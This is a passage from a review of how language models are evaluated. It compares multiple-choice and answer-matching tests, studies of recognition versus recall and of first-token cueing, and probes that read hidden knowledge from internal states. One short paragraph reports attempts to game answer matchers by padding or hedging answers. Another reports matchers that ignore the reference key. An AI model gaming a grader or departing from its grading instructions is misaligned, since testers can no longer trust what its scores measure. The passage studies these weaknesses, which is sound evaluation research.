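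Unlike Chandak and colleagues, Suzgun and colleagues found the same ranking in both formats. They compared only six systems, whose scores in the February test ranged from 69 to 96 percent. Changes of rank were more likely in Chandak and colleagues' comparison, which included 17 models, many with similar scores.

### What the low agreement means

The case for answer matching uses the correctness of written answers as its standard. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what a model will write, as most users do. But low agreement with this standard shows only that multiple choice measures something else, not that it measures recognition poorly. In Frary's spelling example, the version with options would disagree with the dictation even if it perfectly recorded which spellings each pupil could recognise. Chandak and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe multiple choice as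 a reliable measure of how well a model does on multiple-choice tests.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether multiple-choice tests measure recognition well, especially the scores models reach when the question is hidden. To settle this, researchers would need another way to measure recognition, such as checking whether a model keeps choosing the same answer when the wrong options change.

The comparison also favors matchers for a reason unrelated to the format. A matcher grades the same written answer that the trusted verdict is about, whereas a multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt at the question, and models do not always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 50 problems and a 10 percent chance of solving each of another 50. Two independent sets of its written answers would agree on 82 percent of the problems,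 giving a pi of 0.64. The realistic ceiling for multiple choice is a figure like this, not the 0.98 that the best matcher reached. A pi of 0.26 is probably still well below that ceiling, but the gap between the two formats is smaller than the table suggests.

### Faults in the matcher and the reference

Developers will try to do well on whatever test people use, so a matcher must also withstand answers written to exploit it. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that padding an answer or hedging between several possibilities generally did not raise the score and often lowered it, especially when the matcher could only answer yes or no. But the study used the same simple tactics on every question, so more determined attempts might succeed. One small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, was unreliable even without any gaming and sometimes accepted every answer in a set.

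A matcher can also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. A matcher that followed its instructions would then accept responses that matched the wrong reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with the original references to 49.8 percent with random answers of the same type, mainly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any of the four sets of questions.

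Few real answer keys contain errors as absurd as a random substitution, and more plausible wrong answers did less damage. But the result means that some matchers judge the answer themselves when they disagree with the key. This may produce a fairer mark if the key is wrong, but the tester can no longer tell what the score measures.

A matcher that follows the reference faithfully can reject a good answer when the reference is poor. In the news study, the BBC had reported that *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million" viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose "five million", which was marked wrong. Such a matcher would also have rejected "five million" as a written answer.

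### Repairing or replacing the format

In a post announcing the work, *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, Chandak and colleagues argue that the effort now going into harder multiple-choice questions should go into questions for answer matching. Each question should either have one clear answer or come with a list of all acceptable answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA is an early example, because its writers had to produce questions with a single, short and indisputable answer.

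Balepur and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the flaws of multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), conclude that "we do not need to desert MCQA". They agree that the format tests writing and subjective judgement poorly, but consider it suitable for reading comprehension and for tasks in which a model has to compare given answers. They propose fixes drawn from educational testing, several of which change the scoring.

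Negative marking deducts marks for wrong answers and lets a model skip questions. If a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses *c*, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one third, the threshold is 25 percent, so a model that can rule out one option of four still gains on average by guessing. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and the score then depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right as well as on what it knows.

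Another repair, item response theory, estimates the skill of the models and the quality of the questions together. A common version gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that only one model in ten gets a certain question right. If it is the best model, the question is probably just hard. If it is the worst, something is probably wrong with the question, and *a* comes out negative. A simple count of right answers would treat the two cases alike.

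These methods can make a multiple-choice score a better measure of what a model recognises, but they don't require the model to produce an answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore also recommend two formats that do. In one, the model answers without seeing the options, as in answer matching. In the other, it picks an option and explains its choice. This can show that the model reached a right answer for the wrong reason, but someone has to mark the explanation.

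Defenders of multiple choice mostly criticize having people or models judge open-ended replies, which they say is hard to extend to every subject, difficult to reproduce and easy to game. These objections apply less to a matcher that compares each reply with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones for now, because a model that did well only with the matcher would arouse suspicion.

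The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of question people should write next. The record of past repairs supports replacing multiple-choice questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that 23 percent of 39 multiple-choice datasets reported no quality control, and that removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random. Some earlier repairs, such as MMLU-Pro's extra distractors, also introduced new faults. But answer matching needs questions with one short, definite answer, and most existing questions in subjects such as law and history don't have one.

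## Recognising an answer versus recalling it

A model sometimes picks the right option but writes a wrong answer when asked the same question without the options. It may have relied on a clue in the options, or it may have stored the fact without being able to produce it unaided. If it has stored the fact, a different prompt may still elicit the right answer without the options, where a clue in them would no longer help.

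### Why picking is easier than writing

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to rank the right answer above the wrong options, whereas to write the answer itself, it has to rank that answer above everything else it could write.

In an invented example, Ines Varga designed a footbridge at Tarnholm. A model that is asked who designed it, without any options, assigns "Otto Lind" a probability of 30 percent and "Ines Varga" 10 percent, and spreads the rest over many other names, none of which gets more than 2 percent. Its most probable written answer is Lind. If the options are Varga and three of those other names, it should pick Varga, as long as seeing the list doesn't change its preferences. If Lind is among the options, it should pick Lind. The model has the same information about the bridge in all three cases.

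The list of options may also change which answer the model favours. Seeing the name "Ines Varga" may lead the model to retrieve what it has stored about her, including the bridge, even if the name of the bridge did not lead it to retrieve her name.

### Defining encoding and knowing

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The article mentions Love and Money before Paterson, so a direct question names the band and asks for Paterson, while a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

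Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact, meaning that its parameters store it in some form. One gives the model the article up to the words "along with bassist" and lets it continue. The other gives nearly the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Four more test whether the model knows the fact, and these leave out the passage. They are a direct and a reverse question, each phrased once close to the article's wording and once more casually. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

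The model answers every question eight times, and another model grades the replies. If *c* replies to a question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

Replies that are too vague to grade don't count. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four of the written questions without the passage.

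The model always answers the encoding questions without thinking, because thinking might let it work out an answer it has not stored. It answers the written questions both with and without thinking. Its results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
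| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

For fewer than 0.5 percent of facts, a model knew the answer without thinking even though it had failed both encoding questions. The researchers excluded these facts as probable noise.

### What the models store and what they recall

The next table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

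| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

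Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With thinking, these figures fell to 11 and 12 percent. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that it did not encode.

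GPT-4.1, an older model that OpenAI did not train to think at length, knew more of the facts directly than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 did better only when both models were allowed to reason, so a comparison of their knowledge depends on whether the tester turns thinking on.

Calderon and colleagues argue that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13 percent of facts in the smallest model to 32 percent in the largest. But the largest model also encoded far more facts, so it had more to fail on. The share of encoded facts that a model could recall directly rose from about 6 percent in the smallest to about 47 percent in the largest, and by that measure recall improved a great deal with size.

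Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact, but all four to know it. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question, it would encode 99 percent of the facts and know 66 percent, which is close to GPT-5's actual results. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions probably explain less of the gap than in this example. Still, a user who asks only one question will see fewer failures than the profiles suggest.

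The failures were also more common for rare facts, which the definitions don't explain. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Thinking added 11 percentage points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones. Earlier research mostly attributed mistakes about rare facts to models not having stored them. For the strongest models, the bigger problem seems to be recalling them, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

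### Reverse questions

A model that learns "A is B" often cannot give A when asked about B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled facts it had encoded 82.9 percent of the time on direct questions and 74 percent of the time on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse on reverse questions.

With multiple choice, this disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues reason that if models had learned the link in only one direction, reverse questions would be hard in both formats. They conclude that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them.

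Multiple choice can't establish that a model stores a separate link from Paterson to his band, Love and Money, because the options include the band. The model can recall who played bass in Love and Money and match the name, which requires only the link from the band to Paterson. Thinking may help in the same way, since a model can list bands and check the bassist of each. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, nearly closing the gap between them. The results are good evidence that models can use the stored fact to answer reverse questions, but weaker evidence that they store a separate reverse link.

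The options may also help a model guess the answer. For the reverse question, they are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band, so a careful reader can rule it out without knowing anything about Scottish music. If the wrong options for reverse questions are often this easy to eliminate, they could offset a real difficulty with those questions. Testing models on the options alone would measure some of these clues, but Calderon and colleagues do not report such a test.

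The written comparison may also be biased. Both encoding questions ask for the name that appears later in the article, as direct questions do, so selecting encoded facts favours direct questions. The researchers did not write encoding questions in the other direction because the passage would often contain the answer. For GPT-5, the bias can't explain the whole gap, since fewer than 5 percent of the facts failed the encoding test. Even if GPT-5 had answered all the reverse questions about those facts and none of the direct ones, it would have scored about 79 percent on direct questions and 75 percent on reverse ones.

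### Hints in the encoding test

The claim that models store nearly all the facts depends on the encoding test, which could help the model guess. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's city and founding year and names the other three members. A model might use these details to infer a likely answer that it never stored.

The researchers instructed the model that selected the facts to reject any answer that a reader could guess from the preceding text, such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the passage alone. When the researchers raised the threshold for encoding from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, which means they gave the right answer nearly every time.

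None of this rules out good guessing, because a strong model can infer more from a passage than a weak one. Thinking helped much more with facts that passed the encoding test. That could be because thinking brings out stored facts, or because answers that a model can infer from a passage are also easier to work out by thinking. A more direct check would be to run the encoding test on events that happened after a model's training ended, since any successes there would have to come from inference.

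A passage can also help a model retrieve a fact it has stored. The test is designed to provide this help, so a fact that counts as "encoded" may still be of little use. If a model can name the bassist only after reading the opening of the right article, it has stored the name, but someone without the article may never be able to retrieve it.

A clearer limitation is that the test draws only on Wikipedia. Developers probably include Wikipedia in their training data, and the test reproduces its exact wording. The figure of 95 to 98 percent is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only in specialist journals or a few obscure documents. The facts also had to be stable over time and have a single short answer, which excludes other kinds of knowledge, such as how to carry out a procedure.

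Faulty questions seem to be a smaller problem, causing some apparent recall failures but probably not many. People checked all 237 facts for which four strong models failed the same question, and removed 43. They also checked a sample of 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed, and found three errors.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint. They asked a model each question normally, then asked it again with the first token of the correct answer placed at the start of its reply. They call this first-token cueing. If the answer was "Leonardo da Vinci", that token might be "Leon". The model then continued the reply, always choosing the most probable next token. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

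They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on about 12,000 English trivia and search-engine questions. The cue corrected 22 percent of the errors made by the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, and 32 to 33 percent for two other small models. It corrected between 40 and 49 percent for each of the remaining 13.

Llama 3.1 8B made 4,628 errors without the cue. The cue corrected 46 percent of these but also made 5.5 percent of the correct answers wrong. Overall, accuracy rose from 62 to 76 percent. The 70-billion-parameter version made a third fewer errors, but the cue corrected almost the same share of them, 47 percent.

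These gains depended on the first token being correct. A random first token lowered every model's accuracy, and the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points for the two Llama 3.1 models. Beginning the reply with a neutral phrase, "Given the question, my answer is:", barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

Many of these answers seem to go wrong at the first token. The researchers also tried longer pieces of the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer pieces corrected beyond that. But some of the benefit could come from the information in the token. A person who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the fact.

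### Separating recognition from information

To separate these explanations, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same broad type of answer, such as a person or a place, and swapped the cues between them. If one answer was Paris and the other London, they gave the model each question once with the start of "Paris" and once with the start of "London". Using each token as both a right and a wrong cue controls for tokens that make a model confident regardless of the question, as "Leon" does if it nearly always continues as "Leonardo".

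The experiment used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. In the main comparison, the model gave the right and wrong starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. If the model used the cue only as information about how the answer begins, it should then continue either start with equal confidence.

All four models tested readily followed both kinds of cue. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74 percent of questions after the right start and 78 percent after the wrong one. But all four were more confident in the continuation of the right start than in that of the wrong one more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was 67 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 65 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, 64 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 60 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

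This is good evidence that the models had some information about the answer beyond what the cue gave them, but the effect is modest. If a model either recognised the right start or had no preference on each question, these figures would mean it recognised the right start on only 20 to 33 percent of the questions.

The models may also have recognised only part of the fact. A model that knows only that a novelist was Japanese might continue the start of a Japanese name more confidently than the start of a French one. Matching the two starts by probability reduces this problem but may not remove it. Llama 3.1 8B still showed the preference when the researchers paired answers by narrower types, such as cities with cities.

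In another experiment, the models answered each question 16 times, with thinking but without the cue, and the researchers counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Llama 3.1 8B solved 59 percent of all the questions it had originally got wrong, and 77 percent of those that the cue had corrected. The two methods therefore tend to recover the same answers. Sok and colleagues treat success in these attempts as equivalent to the WikiProfile study's test for encoding. But in that test, Calderon and colleagues had the models answer without thinking and required most of the graded replies to be right, whereas one success in 16 could be a lucky guess.

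A model that recognises a correct start to an answer may still be unable to find it. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated answers to each question from 36 different beginnings, one for every letter and digit. At least one of these answers was correct for 64 percent of the questions, but choosing among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50 to 52 percent.

On questions where the model's original answer began with the wrong character, the model continued the correct start more confidently than a typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but more confidently than its own original start only 40 percent of the time. As in the footbridge example, the right answer could beat most alternatives, but often not the wrong answer the model already favoured. A multiple-choice question that leaves out that favourite will therefore be easier than one that includes it, even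 if neither question's wording contains any clues.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model remember where a band played its first concert, since there is nothing to work out, unlike in a mathematics problem. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently correct when they did so. This counts against the explanation that thinking helps by making a model's answers more varied, so that at least one of several attempts is right.

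In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers for each question in two sets of factual questions. With thinking on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, though few questions had those labels.

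Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. The words contain no information about the question, but a model does more computation for every token it processes. Compared with no thinking, the repeated sentence raised accuracy on single attempts from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Beyond a certain length the benefit stopped growing or shrank, and the repeated sentence never fully matched real thinking.

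The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts the model recalled while thinking. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the share of questions answered correctly at least once. Meaningless text of similar length helped much less.

With thinking turned off, one language model could not name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given that list, even after the statement that Birendra was the tenth had been removed. When the list was replaced with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

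In this respect thinking resembles the encoding test, where a passage from Wikipedia surrounds the question with related facts. A model that thinks can write such facts itself, but they may be false. When all the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking were correct, its final answer was right 41 percent of the time on one set of questions and 71 percent on the other. When at least one was false, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. A gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it.

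Even with thinking turned on, a test may not show everything a model can recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that, by default, models trained to reason don't reason about facts as well as they can. Telling them to think step by step helped them recall facts, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers can also improve recall.

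### Clues or stored facts

We can't tell from the size of the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores whether it comes from clues in the options or from recognising the right answer. The exploitation measure counts both, and tests that hide the question don't show what a model does when it can see the question.

The encoding test and first-token cueing are more informative because neither uses answer options. They show that a model that writes a wrong answer often has at least some of the right information, so recognition plausibly explains much of the gap on questions about names, dates and similar facts. These results don't show how much recognition adds to a model's score on a particular multiple-choice test.

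Recognition of stored facts is a much weaker explanation for mathematics, because a model has no stored answer to recognise unless it has memorised the problem. Chandak and colleagues found that a small model picked the right options for problems it could not solve in writing, more likely by elimination or working backwards. The same is true of the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on the news with search switched off, since they could not have stored events that happened after their training.

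WikiProfile could help show whether recognition or clues in the options explain the gap for ordinary facts. Calderon and colleagues compared the two formats only for facts that a model encoded. A tester could instead take all the facts that a model fails to recall in writing and compare its multiple-choice scores on those it encodes and those it doesn't. If the model recognises the answers, it should do much better on the encoded facts and score close to chance on the others. If it relies on clues in the options, the two scores should be similar.

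The comparison would need a version with the question hidden, in case the options for encoded facts contain more clues. It would also help to replace one distractor with the model's own wrong written answer. If the model then chose that answer, its earlier success would have depended on that answer not being among the options. Gemma 3 4B would suit this test, since it failed to encode about 1,200 of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 35, so testing the strongest models this way would require facts from less familiar sources than Wikipedia.

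## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Encoding tests and first-token cues depend on what a model writes. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes before it writes anything. Some of the strongest evidence that models know more than they write comes from probes, but a probe can also detect things other than knowledge.

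### How a probe is built

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token, and the next layer uses these lists to compute its own. To look for knowledge, researchers give the model a question with a proposed answer and record a hidden state, typically at the last token of the answer. They do this for hundreds or thousands of answers and label each state by whether the answer was right or wrong.

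The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number *h*ᵢ in the hidden state by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))).

If a hidden state had only the three numbers 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with a constant of −0.2, the total would be 0.3 and the probability 0.57. Training adjusts the probe's weights until states labelled "right" tend to get high probabilities and other states tend to get low ones. The language model does not change. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task on its own instead of reading the model's solution.

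What a probe learns depends heavily on the examples used to train it. If researchers label a model's own answers as right or wrong, most of the right answers will be to questions it knows and most of the wrong ones to questions it doesn't, so the probe may only learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. If researchers make up the wrong answers instead, the model usually assigns them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect that. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using only questions that the model normally answers correctly. They took its usual answer as the right example, then sampled answers to the same question with more randomness until they got a wrong one.

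Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and keep the best one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that in one small model, probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, and performance levelled off around layer 16. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will look good by luck, so researchers should choose the layer using different questions from those in the final test.

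The test questions must also cover different facts from the training questions, or the probe could score well by remembering answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed duplicate questions and made sure that if a training question asked whom a person had married, that person was not the answer to a test question.

A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right case above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

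### Earlier work

Linear probes date to 2016, according to Dingeto (2026) in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, but researchers started using them to look for knowledge in chatbots more recently. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can estimate, without a probe, how likely their own answers are to be correct. Azaria and Mitchell then trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements.

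Burns and colleagues found a way to do this without labels, by looking for a pattern in the hidden states that, like truth, does not apply to both a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues later questioned whether such methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature of the text.

Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had written.

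Most of these studies tested whether a probe could classify single statements as true or false. Gekhman and colleagues object that a probe could do this by detecting the model's uncertainty. A person can also know that "Otto Lind designed the footbridge at Tarnholm" is false without knowing who designed it.

### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* therefore compares different answers to the same question. The researchers collect plausible answers, give each a score, and form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. *K* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

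*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

A tie counts as a failure. *K*\* is 1 if *K* is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. The full definition of *K* averages over all phrasings of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing to save computation.

*K*\* is the same as option-likelihood scoring on a four-option item when there is one right answer, three wrong ones, and the score is the answer's probability. *Inside-Out* in effect uses a multiple-choice test with many more distractors, drawn from the model's own wrong answers. *K* also gives partial credit, and random scores would produce a *K* of about 0.5.

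Everything depends on how the answers get their scores. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, meaning ones that use only the model's output probabilities:

- the probability that the model writes the answer when asked the question
- the same probability normalised for length, by taking the *n*th root for an answer of *n* tokens
- the probability of "True", which comes from showing the model the question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is correct

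The internal score is the probe's probability that the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average *K* than any external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores for six answers from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" count as right.

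| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

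Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and a method gets a pair right when it scores the right answer above the wrong one. Probability gets three pairs right, because "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" comes last. Normalising for length puts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two pairs right. The "True" score gets five, because "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two. The probe gets all eight right.

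The probe got a perfect score without being confident. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half and rated "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". The scores also depend on which candidate answers are included. If the only answers had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly.

### Results for three models

The full study used about 1,700 questions about which company made a product, who wrote a book, which label a musician recorded for and who a person's spouse was. Each question has a single right answer and too many possible answers for guessing to work well. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also added the answer each model produced by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64 percent of questions.

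Another language model compared every answer with the reference. Based on 1,080 verdicts that people checked, its accuracy was above 99 percent, but wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. For questions about manufacturers, roughly 9 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. A single wrong label can change *K*\* from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, so the researchers relied mainly on *K*.

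The probe had the highest average *K* for every model and every type of question. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For example, if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a relative lead of 40 percent would mean that the probe ranked 70 percent correctly.

The best external score was always the probability of "True". Even without a probe, the models could often identify a right answer that they were unlikely to write. Llama was particularly good at this, which is why its gap was so small.

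The researchers also measured how often each method put a right answer first. The table shows the results in percent.

| Method of choosing an answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Probe's favourite sampled answer | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
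| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma had the largest gap in *K*, but the probe improved its accuracy by only 1 point without the reference answer and 5 points with it. Llama had the smallest gap but gained more, 3 and 12 points. A large gap in *K* can therefore mean that the external scores rank answers badly, even if the probe isn't especially good at finding the right one. Even with the reference answer available, the probe ranked a wrong answer first for about two thirds of the questions.

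### Answers the models never wrote

On average, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong one. They say that in such cases the model knows the answer perfectly but practically never generates it.

This happened on 9 percent of all questions by one count and 7.2 percent by a stricter one. The first counts every case where the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had never written it. The stricter count includes only those cases where no other version of the right answer appeared in the samples and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

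The probability condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 1 percent has only about one chance in 23,000 of never appearing in 1,000 independent samples. The other condition probably explains more of the difference. In the Volvo example, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" but did write "Volvo", so the question could count towards the first figure but not the second. The 7.2 percent figure is the better estimate of how often the models failed to produce a fact that the probe could identify.

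### What else the probe could be detecting

The form of an answer can show whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a predictor using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's hidden states. Wrong answers were easy to spot because they were often fragments.

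The answers in *Inside-Out* are names, so their wording gives a probe fewer cues to rely on. But the "right" training examples all matched the reference answers word for word, while the "wrong" ones came from unusually random sampling. The probe could have learned to prefer names that look like database entries, and the reference answers added to the test came from the same database. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how much this preference helped.

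Probes can also detect whether a question is easy. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states that models computed after reading a question but before writing anything. The probes could predict whether the model's answer would be right, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also worked on sets of factual questions quite different from the trivia they were trained on.

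Some of this information isn't specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's success from another model's hidden states, and this worked about as well as using the model's own. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and pairs of models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own states predicted its success about 5 percent better for facts and no better for mathematics.

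These findings are a serious problem for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, but less so for *Inside-Out*, whose probe ranks candidate answers to the same question. A question's difficulty is the same for every candidate, so the probe can't use it to decide which answer to rank first. However, it can use partial knowledge. A model that knows only that a singer recorded in Nashville could favour the right record label over most of the wrong ones.

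### Whether the outputs contain the same information

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. Another prompt or a better way of combining the probabilities might close some of the gap between the probe and these scores. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. However, the study tested only one kind of probe, and a better one might find more hidden knowledge.

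An experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows how much a small change to the external score can matter. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The model answered "YES" every time, so it got 50 percent right, yet a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

Most of this information was also in the model's output probabilities. The model always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", but the margin was larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this margin gave an AUC of 0.89. Counting an answer as "YES" only if the margin was large enough raised accuracy to 81 percent. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. With thinking enabled, accuracy reached 90 percent, the same as the probe's.

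Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier research called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their conclusion is convincing for studies that compare a probe with a model's final answers. But a bias towards "YES" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores. If a model is biased towards calling any answer "True", all the scores rise, but their order can stay the same.

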